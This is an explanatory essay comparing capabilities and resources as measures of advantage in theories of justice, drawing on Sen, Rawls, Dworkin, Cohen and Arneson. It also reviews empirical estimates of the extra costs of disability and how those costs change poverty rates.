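# Capabilities versus resources as the measure of all-purpose advantage

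## What question do resources and capabilities answer?

Resources and capabilities are competing answers to the question of what makes one person better off than another for purposes of justice. Political philosophers and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether to judge this by the goods a person holds (her resources) or by what she is able to do and be (her capabilities). Suppose two women live in the same street on the same income, but one walks wherever she likes and the other uses a wheelchair and can go only where there are ramps and lifts. An observer who compares their incomes finds them equally well off, while an observer who compares their freedom to get about does not. Neither has made a factual mistake. They disagree about which facts make up a person's all-purpose advantage, or how well placed she is to pursue whatever aims she may have.

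The dispute takes its usual name from *Equality of What?* (1979), by the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Favouring equality settles very little, because nearly everyone favours equality of something. A reviewer of Sen's later work remarked in the London Review of Books that even libertarians want everyone to have the same right to exert themselves in the market untaxed. Equality of one thing also tends to bring inequality of another. For example, identical rations of food nourish people unequally, because people differ in weight, age and health. A measure of advantage lets a policymaker say who is worse off and an egalitarian say what she wants to equalise.

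The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, takes the question to be about what matters fundamentally, rather than what causes it or is evidence of it. For example, a government that wanted its citizens to be equally happy but knew nothing about their tastes might sensibly equalise their incomes, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) pointed out in *What Is Equality?*, but its measure would still be happiness. Cohen also takes proposals to equalise something to mean that people should be as equal as possible in that respect, within the limits set by other values. An argument that equal welfare would conflict with parents' generosity to their children therefore does not show that welfare is the wrong thing to measure.

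### Welfare, resources, capabilities

On the welfare view, people are equal when they are equally satisfied. Some philosophers mean by this enjoyment, or more broadly an agreeable state of consciousness, and others mean getting what one prefers, whether or not one ever learns of it. Utilitarians use welfare as their measure and seek the greatest total, but one could use the same measure and seek equal welfare, or the most welfare for whoever has least. Sen uses the term "welfarism" for the general position that only people's utilities bear on how good a state of affairs is. The welfare view is appealing because money seems to matter for the sake of the lives people make with it. Dworkin, who rejects equality of welfare, grants that looking only at resources can seem like mistaking the means for the end. One problem with the view is that satisfaction depends on what people have learned to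 expect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, very sick people may say, and believe, that their health is fine.

Resourcists compare people by what they hold or what institutions assign to them, such as income, wealth and legal rights, without considering what each person can do with these things. The appeal is neutrality, since resourcists compare people's general-purpose means to build a good life without taking a view on what a good life is. Sen was arguing against the list of such means that the American philosopher John Rawls gives in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). Dworkin's own theory is also resourcist, although it covers internal as well as external resources, as Ingrid Robeyns notes in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*.

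Sen proposed measuring advantage by what people are actually able to do and be. In the 1979 lecture he spoke of "basic capabilities", such as the ability to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the social life of the community. He objected to counting only goods because people differ in how much they can do with the same goods. He presented his proposal as an extension of Rawls's approach. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later drew up a list of central capabilities that constitutions should guarantee to everyone up to a threshold.

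Dworkin's example of a wealthy man drawing up his will shows how the candidate measures differ. One of the man's children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third needs money to go into politics, a fourth is a poet with humble needs, and a fifth is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants his children to be equal in welfare, he will leave them unequal sums, and he must decide whether the playboy's tastes count in the same way as the blindness. If he wants them to be equal in resources, and they are about equally rich already, he may well split the estate evenly. A father who wanted them to be equal in capabilities, a case Dworkin does not discuss, would presumably leave more to the blind child and nothing extra to the playboy. This comes close to what Dworkin takes to be the common intuition, which places the politician and the sculptor somewhere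 between those two.

### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls needs a measure because his theory refers to "the least advantaged". It has two principles. Everyone is to have the same extensive set of basic liberties; and social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. To apply the part about the least advantaged, which Rawls calls the difference principle, one has to know who they are. His answer is that they are the people with the smallest share of primary goods over a complete life. He set out the list, with a reason for each item, in an essay for Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection by philosophers and economists:

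- the basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, liberty of conscience, freedom of association and the political liberties, which people need in order to develop a sense of justice and to form and revise a view of how to live;
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation against a background of diverse opportunities, without which people cannot pursue their ends or act on a decision to change them;
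- the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility, which give scope to a person's capacities for self-government and social life;
- income and wealth, which have an exchange value and so help with a wide range of ends, whatever they happen to be;
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning those features of basic institutions that citizens normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth.

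A just society already guarantees everyone the same basic liberties and fair opportunity, so its citizens can differ only in the last three items. Weighing those three against one another is difficult. Rawls suggests asking which combination it would be rational for a representative member of the least advantaged group to prefer, and he admits that the answer will rest partly on intuition. In the 1982 essay he mostly avoids the problem by using the simplest form of the principle, in which income and wealth alone determine who is worst off, so the two women in the same street count as equally well off.

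In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described primary goods as things a rational person wants whatever else she wants. With more of them, people can generally count on more success in carrying out their intentions, whatever those are. This left it unclear whether the list rests on human psychology or on a moral ideal. Rawls later chose the ideal, redefining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life and have two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice, and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He now said that a survey of the ends people happen to share could not produce the list, and might find few shared ends or none. The revision gives the list a firmer basis but a narrower use. Rawls recommends it for judging a society's basic institutions, and says that whether primary goods are the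 right basis for comparison anywhere else is a separate question.

Citizens must also be able to apply the measure in public. Rawls assumes that people in a free society hold conflicting views of the good life which nobody can rank on a common scale. They will not agree on how to estimate one another's happiness, much less on the worth of one another's plans, but they can agree on a list of things that everyone normally needs. Anyone can check whether a country protects liberty of conscience by looking at its laws and how officials interpret and enforce them, without inquiring into people's states of mind. Rawls concedes that measures of income and wealth are not easy to devise, but once a measure exists, a citizen's relative standing is in principle a public matter. The difference principle simplifies the task further, because after identifying the least advantaged group, citizens need only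 determine which arrangement that group does better under, not how far its members trail everyone else.

Cohen agrees that having officials monitor people's happiness could be intolerable, and he imagines one from a Ministry of Equality calling to ask whether one is unusually happy today. But he thinks this is a reason against enforcing equal welfare, not against the claim that welfare is what people should have in equal amounts. His reply is a good one if the aim is to find the true measure of advantage, regardless of who will use it. It has less force against Rawls, because he wants a standard that citizens can hold one another to, and a measure that nobody could apply in public is bad for that purpose.

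### Expensive tastes

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that primary goods take no account of differences in people's preferences. In his essay for Sen and Williams, Rawls restates the objection with two people, one satisfied with a diet of milk, bread and beans, the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If they have equal incomes, only the first is content. Measured by welfare, the second is worse off, and anyone who aims at equal welfare will have to give him more money.

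Rawls accepts the facts but rejects the claim. He argues that people help form their own tastes, so it is reasonable to expect them to manage on a fair share. To say otherwise is to treat citizens as "passive carriers of desires". The bean eater has presumably adjusted her tastes to the income she could expect, and it would be unfair to leave her with less in order to spare someone else the results of poor foresight or self-discipline. Measuring advantage in primary goods leaves people responsible for their ends in this way. Rawls acknowledges that his argument assumes people can revise their preferences to suit what they can expect to have. Although Sen disagrees with Rawls, he also thinks it an advantage of primary goods that nobody gets extra income for needing champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer.

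Cohen agrees that the case defeats equality of welfare, but he denies that it supports primary goods. If the trouble with the wine lover's claim is that he is responsible for his tastes, it is enough to stop compensating people for shortfalls they brought on themselves. One can do that without primary goods by aiming at equal *opportunity* for welfare, which the philosopher Richard Arneson defends. Cohen also finds it hard to reconcile Rawls's reply with what Rawls says about effort. Rawls refuses to reward effort as such because a person's willingness to try depends partly on natural gifts, and nobody can separate out the part that deserves credit. Yet he makes people bear the whole cost of tastes that they had only "some part" in forming.

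Cohen seems right that the example rules out less than Rawls supposed. It is a reason not to measure advantage by the satisfaction people end up with, but it doesn't help us choose between resources and capabilities, because on an ordinary income the wine lover can feed himself and go about his life as well as the bean eater can.

### Functionings and capabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates Sen's terms with a bicycle. The bicycle is a resource, which its owner wants because it gets her around faster than walking. Getting around is a *functioning*, which is something a person does or is. Other functionings include being well nourished and being educated. How much the bicycle helps her get around depends on *conversion factors*. These can be personal, such as whether she has learned to ride and is physically able to; social, such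 as a custom against women cycling; or environmental, such as the state of the roads.

A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The owner of the bicycle has the capability to ride to work if she could do so if she chose, and she keeps it on days when she takes the bus. The word "real" excludes opportunities that exist only on paper. A woman may have a legal right to vote and still lack the capability if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. A capability in this sense therefore depends on a person's circumstances, not only on her strength or skill. A strong and practised rider lacks the capability to cycle in a town where women are not allowed to.

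A person's *capability set* is all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, from which she chooses one. Combinations matter because things that are possible separately may not be possible together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent who could either take a job with long hours and a long commute or look after her children at home, but not both. If a bicycle and a safe road shortened her commute enough for her to be back when school ends, she could do both. A list of her separate opportunities would not show this gain, because each was already open to her.

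Counting what people could do, as well as what they do, matters when someone turns down an opportunity. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Philosophers disagree about whether harmful or trivial doings count as functionings. Some keep the term for things that people have reason to value. Others would include the ability to pollute or to kill, because they think such abilities also affect how well off people are.

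Researchers in artificial intelligence face a similar choice when they measure how much power an AI agent has. They can count what it holds, such as money or computing power, or they can ask what it could bring about from its present position. Their vocabulary can mislead readers of Sen, because in AI writing "capability" usually means how well a system performs tasks. "Skill" is a better word for that, because a system can be very skilled and still have almost no real opportunity to do anything if nobody has connected it to the outside world.

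## Why can equal resources leave people unequally free?

Equal resources can leave people unequally free because people differ in how much they can do with the same goods. Sen based his case for capabilities on these differences in his 1979 lecture. He took the example of a disabled man whom most people would want to help and argued by elimination, asking whether any of the usual ways of comparing people could give a reason for helping him.

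### A disabled man and three principles

Sen starts by asking how a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total utility, would divide a fixed sum between two people. Each gets utility only from his own share, and each further pound adds a little less than the one before. The utilitarian will move money from one person to the other until the last pound adds equally to both. If the two got the same utility from the same income, they would end up with equal shares and equal utility, which Sen calls "egalitarianism by serendipity". But in his example, A is disabled and gets half as much utility from any given income as B, a "pleasure-wizard". At equal incomes, another pound would add more to B's utility, so the utilitarian takes money from A to give to B. A is then worse off both because he has less money and because he gets less utility from it.

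In an invented example, £100 is divided between A and B, and an income of *y* pounds gives A a utility of √*y* and B a utility of 2√*y*. With £50 each, A's utility is 7.1 and B's is 14.1. A utilitarian gives A £20 and B £80, which raises the total from 21.2 to 22.4 but lowers A's utility to 4.5. Someone who wants both men to have the same total utility gives A £80 and B £20, so that each has 8.9. Someone who applies Rawls's difference principle, with income standing in for primary goods, counts the men as equally well off at £50 each and keeps that split, giving A nothing extra for his disability.

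Sen does not claim that disabled people always gain less from extra money. A man who needs a wheelchair and cannot afford one might gain far more than anyone else, and a utilitarian would then favour him. Sen objects that nothing in utilitarianism guarantees this. A utilitarian cannot fix the problem by declaring that a disabled person's gains count for more, because the utility figures would then record the utilitarian's moral priorities and no longer describe how that person is faring.

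Rawls defended leaving disabled people out because he worried that hard cases distract our moral perception by making us think of people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen replies that hard cases do exist, and that ignoring disability for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

So far, equality of total utility seems to give the right answer. But Sen then supposes that the disabled man is as happy as other people, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition, because he expects little and is easily delighted, or because he believes that heaven will reward him. In the numerical example, this adds 7.1 to A's utility at every income. With £50 each, both men now have a utility of 14.1, so a believer in equal total utility would leave their incomes unchanged. A utilitarian would still give A £20, because the fixed addition doesn't change how much utility he would gain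 from another pound.

| What the distributor equalises | A's share | A's share if he is cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from the last pound (utilitarianism) | £20 | £20 |
| Income, standing in for primary goods (difference principle) | £50 | £50 |
| Total utility | £80 | £50 |

Sen concludes that if a cheerful man who cannot get about has a claim to help, it rests on what he is unable to do. The claim does not come from the utility he would gain, from any lack of utility or from a shortage of primary goods. Combining these three principles would not support it either, since none of them gives him more than half of what is being divided.

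Sen's argument is weakest where it assumes that a disabled man should get help even if he is content. A person who thinks that only satisfaction matters can answer that the man has no special claim. Sen offers several reasons for the man's good cheer, and they don't support the argument equally well. If he is cheerful because he expects little, his contentment is suspect, because people whom society has treated badly often stop desiring what they think they cannot have, as Sen argued in *The Standard of Living* (1985). If he just has a sunny temperament, the argument depends on the intuition that he should get help anyway. That intuition is strong. It would be odd for a health service to refuse someone a wheelchair because he seemed happy enough without it.

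### The charge of fetishism

Sen accuses Rawls's approach of "fetishism", a term that recalls Marx's attack on commodity fetishism. He means that Rawls locates advantage in the goods themselves, when it is really a relationship between goods and persons. Utilitarians avoid this mistake because they value income for the happiness it brings, but Sen objects that they look only at a person's "mental reaction" to what he has. He hopes that looking at capabilities will take account of the relationship between goods and persons without depending on how people feel about what they have.

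"Fetishism" is a harsh word for what Rawls does, because he did not forget that primary goods are means. He picked them because they help people pursue their ends, and Sen himself remarks that Rawls refers to capabilities when explaining why the goods matter. Rawls measures income and the social bases of self-respect, whereas Sen would measure what income does and self-respect itself. Rawls chose to measure the means because citizens can more easily check one another's holdings in public.

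How well goods indicate what people can do with them depends on how similar people are. Sen concedes that if people were very similar, an index of primary goods "might be quite a good way of judging advantage", but he denies that they are. Needs vary with health, longevity, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and body size. This matters for Rawls's defence because a theorist could treat a few severe disabilities separately, but not differences that run through the whole population. Sen's lecture does not estimate how large these differences are in practice.

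### From goods to capability sets

Sen gave the idea a mathematical form in his book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). The economists Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out the model in stages:

- A person *i* holds a bundle of goods, *x*ᵢ, such as a loaf of bread and a bus ticket.
- A function *c* turns the goods into their characteristics, *c*(*x*ᵢ). Bread has calories and protein. This function is the same for everyone, since a loaf contains the same calories whoever owns it.
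- A "utilization function" *f*ᵢ turns characteristics into functionings. The person chooses it from a set *F*ᵢ of the ways of using things that are feasible for her. She might eat the bread herself or serve it to guests.
- The result is a list of functionings, *b*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*c*(*x*ᵢ)), which records how well nourished she is, how much she gets about, and so on.

If her goods are fixed, the combinations she can reach are those she gets by trying every way of using them. Usually she can also choose which goods to have. Write *X*ᵢ for all the bundles within her reach, given her income and rights. Her capability set is then

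*Q*ᵢ = { *f*(*c*(*x*)) : *f* is in *F*ᵢ and *x* is in *X*ᵢ }.

A resourcist compares people by *X*ᵢ, the bundles of goods they can choose from, and Sen compares them by *Q*ᵢ, the combinations of functionings they can achieve with those goods. The two measures differ because *Q*ᵢ also depends on *F*ᵢ, the conversion functions, which represent the effects of a person's body and surroundings.

Sen found an early version of this reasoning in the work of the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. To estimate how well the French were living, Lagrange converted all vegetable foods into the amount of wheat with the same nutritional value, all meat into beef, and all drinks into wine. In the model's terms, he was working out *c*. He also saw that soldiers and Parisians needed meat and vegetables in different proportions, which was a first step towards letting *f* vary.

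The model does not rank the results. A person's functionings form a list of different things, and turning that list into one number requires a further "valuation function", as explained in a passage from the book quoted in *Sen on well-being* (2011). Comparing sets of these lists is even harder.

Basu and López-Calva also describe a simpler version by the economist Carmen Herrero, who leaves out characteristics and assigns a capability set directly to each bundle of goods. She keeps the subscript *i* because the set depends on who holds the goods. She assumes that having more goods never takes options away.

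### Two people on £55 a week

Ann and Ben each have £55 a week to spend on food and bus travel. A day's food and a return bus ticket cost £5 each. They need the same amount of food, but Ben cannot travel without a companion, who also needs a ticket, so a trip costs Ann £5 and Ben £10. The functionings to compare are how many days a week each eats properly and how many trips each makes.

Ann can have any combination of days and trips that totals no more than 11, including at most seven days. Each trip counts double for Ben, so his days plus twice his trips can total no more than 11.

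| Days of proper food | Most trips Ann can make | Most trips Ben can make |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

Ann and Ben have equal incomes, but if only whole days and whole trips count, Ann's capability set contains 68 combinations and Ben's contains 36. Every combination open to Ben is also open to Ann, so we can tell that her set is larger without deciding how many meals a trip is worth.

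No amount of extra money would make Ben's set of options identical to Ann's. With another £20 a week, he can eat every day and make four trips, as Ann can. But if he would rather eat on five days and travel more, he can make only five trips, while Ann can make six. He would need £110 a week to have every combination open to Ann, and then he could also eat every day and make seven trips, which she cannot. The right amount of compensation depends on which combinations matter most, which depends on how one weighs the different functionings. The bus company could avoid the problem by letting companions travel free. Ben's trips would then cost the same as Ann's, and the two would have identical sets on £55 each.

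Suppose the town library is up a flight of steps with no ramp, Ben uses a wheelchair, and we count using the library as a third functioning. Some of Ann's combinations include it, but none of Ben's do, whether he has £55 a week or £550. More money helps only when what a person lacks is for sale, and Ben cannot buy a way into someone else's building. He could offer to pay for a ramp, but the owner would have to agree. If the owner builds one, Ben's capability set grows while his income stays the same.

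The example also shows that the resource and capability rankings agree if everyone faces the same prices and has the same conversion functions. Whoever has more money can then buy anything a poorer person can and use it in all the same ways, so her capability set contains the poorer person's. If conversion differs, two people with equal incomes can have unequal sets, so some distributions of income will make the rankings disagree. Agreement under every distribution therefore requires shared conversion functions, or at least functions that open the same options for the same money. This makes Sen's concession about similar people precise.

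The rankings might still agree by chance in a particular society, for example if the healthiest people also had the most money. Modest differences in conversion also matter little when incomes are far apart, as they would be if Ben had £110 a week. Even if people convert resources equally well, a resourcist who counts several primary goods could still weigh them badly in an index, for example when one person has more income and another has wider legal liberties.

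### Personal, social and environmental factors

The condition fails because so many things affect conversion. Sen lists many for food alone. A person needs more food to reach the same level of nutrition if she has a high metabolic rate or a large body, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has a disease that makes absorption difficult, all of which are personal factors. An environmental factor is a cold climate, which also raises her needs. A social factor is custom, which may require her to use some of her food for entertaining, ceremonies or festivals. Hard physical work raises her needs too, and it could be classed as personal or social depending on why she does it.

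Such factors can make people with equal resources unequally well off, and can even leave someone with more resources worse off than someone with fewer. Sen imagines two poor men, one of whom has a higher income and buys and eats more food. But he also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he ends up more undernourished than the poorer man. Sen thinks he obviously does not have the higher standard of living, at least in terms of nourishment.

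Adam Smith recognized the role of social factors as early as 1776. In *The Wealth of Nations*, he observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of the Europe of his day a respectable labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Appearing in public without shame is the same functioning in both societies, but it requires more goods where other people dress better.

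Sen uses Smith's point to explain why poverty lines rise as countries grow richer. Being well nourished may take much the same goods everywhere, but visiting friends or keeping up with what others are talking about takes more in a country where most people have cars and televisions. The same capability can therefore require a larger income in a richer country, so poverty can be relative in terms of income but absolute in terms of capabilities. Rhodes Boyson, a British minister, gave a more strained explanation in Parliament in 1984. He said that people on the American poverty line earned more than fifty times the average income in India, and suggested that people who earn more like to believe in poverty so that they can be pleased not to be poor themselves.

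The three labels are more useful for finding remedies than for assigning blame. Ben cannot use the library because of both his legs and the building's design, and changing either would be enough. Calling the factor "personal" suggests medical treatment or extra income, while calling it "environmental" suggests a ramp. His capability set is the same under either label, since it shows only that he cannot get in.

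### Is capability the missing measure?

Sen argues more successfully against primary goods and utility than for capabilities. He points out at the end of the lecture that his criticisms hold even if his proposal fails. Other egalitarians have accepted the criticisms and drawn different conclusions.

In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities* (1990), Cohen argues that Sen gave two different answers, under one name, to the question of what to equalise. In the lecture Sen describes a basic capability as "a person being able to do certain basic things", but he also describes his proposal as a shift from goods to "what goods do to human beings". Cohen calls what goods do for people "midfare", because it comes after having the goods and before getting utility from them. The difference is hard to see with the wheelchair, which benefits its user by making him able to get about. It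 is clearer with a baby, who benefits greatly from food without choosing to be nourished or exercising any real ability. Cohen also gives the example of killing insects that carry malaria, which protects people without requiring them to do anything.

Sen later answered that ridding a district of malaria does add to people's freedom, even if others do the spraying, because it lets people live as they would choose. This seems right for adults but is hard to extend to babies, who have no view about how to live.

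Sen's formal model fits babies better than the word "capability" does. In his 1985 lectures, Sen says that a person's freedom depends on how good her alternatives are as well as how many she has, so a set containing only a good option is, in an important sense, better than a set containing only a bad one. The nourished baby can therefore be assigned a set with one good element and the hungry baby a set with one bad element, which makes the nourished baby's set better. But the difference between the sets reflects only the babies' condition, not their freedom. Cohen's objection therefore holds against the claim that advantage consists in being able to do things, though Sen's capability sets can still register the nourished baby's advantage.

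Sen's main reason for counting choice as well as midfare is the difference between fasting and starving, which disappears if one looks only at what food has done for people's bodies. He makes the same point with a person who chooses one way of life out of four and then loses the other three. She goes on living as before, but Sen thinks it reasonable to say that she has lost something. Basu and López-Calva consider someone who stays in Poland instead of going to Florida. To judge how well off he is, they want to know whether he preferred Poland, lacked the fare or failed to get a visa.

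Describing functionings more finely can accommodate such cases. Sen suggests counting "choosing A when B is also available" as a different functioning from choosing A when there is no B. Fasting is then a different achievement from starving, and a list of what people achieve contains some information about what else they could have done. Because one must know the options before describing the choice, Basu and López-Calva separate basic functionings, such as being nourished, from the functioning of choosing among them.

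Together, the examples of fasting and the baby show that a person's condition and her options both matter. Sen is closer to Cohen on this than his vocabulary suggests. In 1985 he wrote that it was right "to a great extent" to judge living standards by the functionings people achieve, and he gave less weight to the options they didn't use. Basu and López-Calva would ideally record both the set of functionings a person could choose from and the combination she achieved.

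Richard Arneson drew a different conclusion from cases like Ben's. In *Equality and Equality of Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), he pictures each person's life as a branching tree of choices, where each route offers some expected amount of preference satisfaction. Two people have equal opportunity for welfare if their best routes offer the same amount, their second-best routes do too, and so on. They must also be about equally able to find and follow the good routes, unless any shortfall is their own responsibility. A disabled man who must spend much of his income on getting around has poorer routes than others on the same income, so Arneson can agree that equal incomes are unfair to him. Sen's objection to the difference principle therefore gives no reason to prefer capabilities to opportunity for welfare.

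The cheerful man decides the matter in Sen's favour only if welfare means enjoyment, and Arneson takes it to mean the satisfaction of preferences. A cheerful man who would still much rather be able to get about has worse prospects of getting what he prefers, so he still has a claim. He loses it only if he no longer wants to get about. Even then, Arneson can reply that what counts is what a person would prefer after calm and informed thought, which is not far from Sen's own appeal to what people would value on "serious and fearless reflection". The two would still disagree about someone who had thought carefully and did not mind being unable to get about. On Arneson's view he has no claim to a wheelchair, whereas Sen can say that he lacks a basic capability whether he minds or not.

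Cohen's own proposal is equal access to advantage, where advantage includes welfare but is wider. He wants egalitarians to remove inequalities that come from bad luck and leave those that come from choice, so he asks why a person gets little out of her resources. His examples include a man who buys food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market, and a patient who needs costly kidney dialysis. Both need more money than other people to reach the same welfare, but Cohen thinks only the patient has a claim to it. He places people who are simply grumpy between these two cases, because it is hard to say whether they are at fault.

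If we measure capability sets, we can deal with the Fortnum's customer without inquiring into his character. He could walk to the market, so the cheaper food and everything he could do with the savings are already in his set. The patient has no such alternative. But a capability set describes only what a person can do now, not how she came to be in that position. A man who lost a leg through his own reckless driving and a man who lost one to a falling tree may have the same set. Cohen would want to know how each man lost his leg before deciding what he was owed.

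## How large are the differences that a resource count misses?

For disability, the differences are large enough to change who counts as poor, although estimates of their size vary widely. In Ireland in 2022, 24% of disabled people had incomes below the poverty line. When economists allowed for the extra costs of disability, the figure was 75%, 65% or 24%, depending on the calculation. Disability is the best-studied case because surveys ask about it and because many of the extra things disabled people need have a price. Comparisons of income with hunger, schooling and housing are broader but less precise.

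### The standard-of-living method

It is hard to find out what a disability costs by asking disabled people. They can't easily say how much they would spend on heating or laundry if they were not disabled, and people who cannot afford something they need will report no spending on it. Answers also vary with the sample. *Comparing incomes when needs differ* (Zaidi and Burchardt, 2003) cites two surveys whose results differ widely. In 2001 prices, interviews with a random sample of nearly 10,000 disabled adults in 1985 gave about £21 a week for severe disabilities, while a campaigning organisation's telephone survey of its own members in 1988 gave £81.

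Zaidi and Burchardt used an indirect approach, the *standard-of-living method*, which Berthoud, Lakey and McKay had proposed in 1993. They compared households with and without a disabled member at the same income, and asked how much more money would bring the first up to the living standard of the second. In the simplest version,

*S* = α*Y* + β*D* + γ*X* + *k*,

where *S* is an indicator of the household's living standard, *Y* is its income, *D* is disability, *X* stands for other characteristics such as age and number of children, and *k* is a constant. Disability lowers *S*, so β is negative. Each extra pound raises *S* by α, so it takes −β/α pounds to make up for the disability.

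The indicator has to respond to income, and disability must not affect how much people want the thing it measures. Spending on home helps would fail the second test. Zaidi and Burchardt's main indicator was whether a household had any savings, and their data came from the 1996/97 Family Resources Survey of 25,000 UK households. They measured disability on a severity scale, and the highest score in the data was 22. A man who could not recognise a friend across the road, and had some trouble reading newsprint and following conversations, scored 1.5.

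The model fitted best with the logarithm of income, which makes the cost a share of income instead of a fixed sum. For single adults below pension age, α was 0.753 and β was −0.035 per point of severity, so each point cost about 4.6% of income, give or take 2.9 percentage points. At this group's average income of £170 a week after housing costs, someone with a score of 9 had extra costs of about £70 a week. Single pensioners had the highest costs relative to income, at 7.8% per point. Couples generally had lower costs relative to income, perhaps because a partner can provide care that someone living alone has to buy.

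These figures cover only extra spending. They leave out the earnings that disabled people and their carers lose, as well as anything that money cannot buy, such as a way for Ben to get into the library.

### Poverty rates before and after correction

Official income statistics include disability benefits but not the costs they are meant to cover, so disabled people look better off than they are. Zaidi and Burchardt calculated poverty rates with the benefits included, with the benefits removed, and with their own estimates of extra costs deducted. Each time they drew the poverty line at 60% of the median for that version of income.

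| Measure of income | Disabled people in poverty | Non-disabled people in poverty | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including disability benefits | 35.1% | 23.0% | 25.1% |
| Excluding disability benefits | 42.2% | 23.1% | 26.2% |
| After deducting estimated extra costs | 60.8% | 21.6% | 28.1% |

In *A Monetary Approach to Capability Measurement of the Disabled*, Kuklys (2004) connected this kind of correction to Sen's theory. She set out the assumptions under which needs-adjusted household income can stand in for capability, and used UK data to estimate how far disability reduces a person's capability set. Replacing ordinary income with her measure changed British poverty figures greatly.

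The Irish figures come from Doorley, Kakoulidou and Simon (2025), in *Adjusting Estimates of Poverty for the Cost of Disability*. They applied the standard-of-living method to a 2022 survey of 4,660 households. They estimated the cost of disability at 59% of a household's disposable income when the indicator was a list of 15 items that a household might lack, such as a warm coat, a week's holiday or a car, and at 52% when it was whether the household had difficulty making ends meet.

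Their poverty rate for the whole population, using the second indicator, can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The coefficient on log income is 1.291 and the coefficient on disability is −0.667. Dividing 0.667 by 1.291 gives 0.52, or 52% of income.
2. Doorley and colleagues subtract the cost from the income of every household with a disabled member, adjust all incomes for household size, and set a new poverty line at 60% of the new median.
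3. The share of disabled people below the line rises from 24.5% to 65.0%. The share of non-disabled people rises from 10.4% to 13.2%, because some of them live with a disabled person.
4. The published rates imply that disabled people make up 19.6% of the population. The overall rate is therefore 0.196 × 65.0 + 0.804 × 13.2, or 23.4%, up from 13.1%.

The second step probably exaggerates the effect. In a model that uses log income, dividing one coefficient by the other gives a difference between logarithms, which is close to a percentage only when it is small. The average Irish household with a disabled member had €944 a week, and Doorley and colleagues put its extra costs at €555 on the first indicator, which would leave €389. But the same coefficients imply that a non-disabled household could live equally well on about €524, so the right deduction is about €420 rather than €555. As compensation,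 €555 is too little, because the disabled household would need about €756 more to live as well as a non-disabled household on €944.

The problem is worse at high levels of severity. Zaidi and Burchardt's figures imply extra costs of £551 a week for a severely disabled couple below pension age with an income of £405. The couple might well need another £551, but subtracting it from £405 gives a negative income. Corrected poverty rates of 60% or more are therefore likely to be too high, even if the underlying coefficients are right.

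### How firm are the estimates?

Doorley and colleagues also tried a method based on what households spend. From a 2015/16 expenditure survey, they estimated that a disabled adult needs only 9% more than a non-disabled one. Allowing for this raised the poverty rate of disabled people from 20% to 24%. The starting rate is lower than the official 24% because this method also gives different weights to other adults and to children. But spending data don't measure what people go without. The survey also seems to have missed many disabled people, who made up 6% of its adults, compared with 18% in the 2022 survey. Doorley and colleagues put more trust in the standard-of-living results and suggest treating the spending-based rate as a lower bound.

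The standard-of-living results depend on the choice of indicator. When Zaidi and Burchardt replaced savings with ownership of consumer durables, the cost per point of severity hardly changed for single people below pension age. For couples with one disabled partner, it fell from 4.3% of income to 1.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another drawback of savings is that they depend on past income as well as present needs. Someone who has been disabled for twenty years may have saved little because she earned little, and the method would count some of her lost earnings as extra costs.

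Estimates also depend on how disability is defined. In *Estimating the extra costs of disability*, Morris and Zaidi (2020) studied people aged 50 to 65 in 15 European countries. They estimated the extra cost at 44% of income for households where an adult reported a work-related disability, but 30% where an adult received disability benefits.

For the UK, *Disability Price Tag 2025* (2025), from Scope, a disability charity that campaigns on the issue, estimated the extra cost of disability at £1,095 a month for the average disabled household, based on the Family Resources Survey. This is not directly comparable with an older figure of £550 a month, which came from interviews with 800 disabled adults, as Touchet explains in *The Disability Price Tag*. Scope has since moved to the standard-of-living method and from costs per person to costs per household.

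The size of the correction is therefore uncertain, but most of these studies find that disability takes up a substantial share of income. A resourcist who compares incomes without adjusting them for disability will miss a good deal of hardship. Whether she could make that adjustment and still be a resourcist is a separate question.

### Poor in income and poor in other ways

One can also skip income and look directly at how people live. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with researchers at Oxford, has three equally weighted dimensions:

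- **Health** consists of nutrition and child mortality, each with a weight of 1/6. A household is deprived in nutrition if any member for whom there is information is undernourished, leaving out adults of 70 or over.
- **Education** consists of years of schooling and school attendance, also 1/6 each. A household is deprived in schooling if no member old enough to have done so has completed six years.
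- **Standard of living** consists of cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets, each with a weight of 1/18.

A household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations, and everyone in it counts as poor if the score is at least 1/3. Suppose a family cooks with wood, shares a toilet with the neighbours and has no electricity. Its score is 3/18, which is below the threshold. If one of the children also stops going to school, the score rises to 6/18 and they all count as poor. A country's index value is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score, so it falls if poor people become less deprived, even when none of them escapes poverty.

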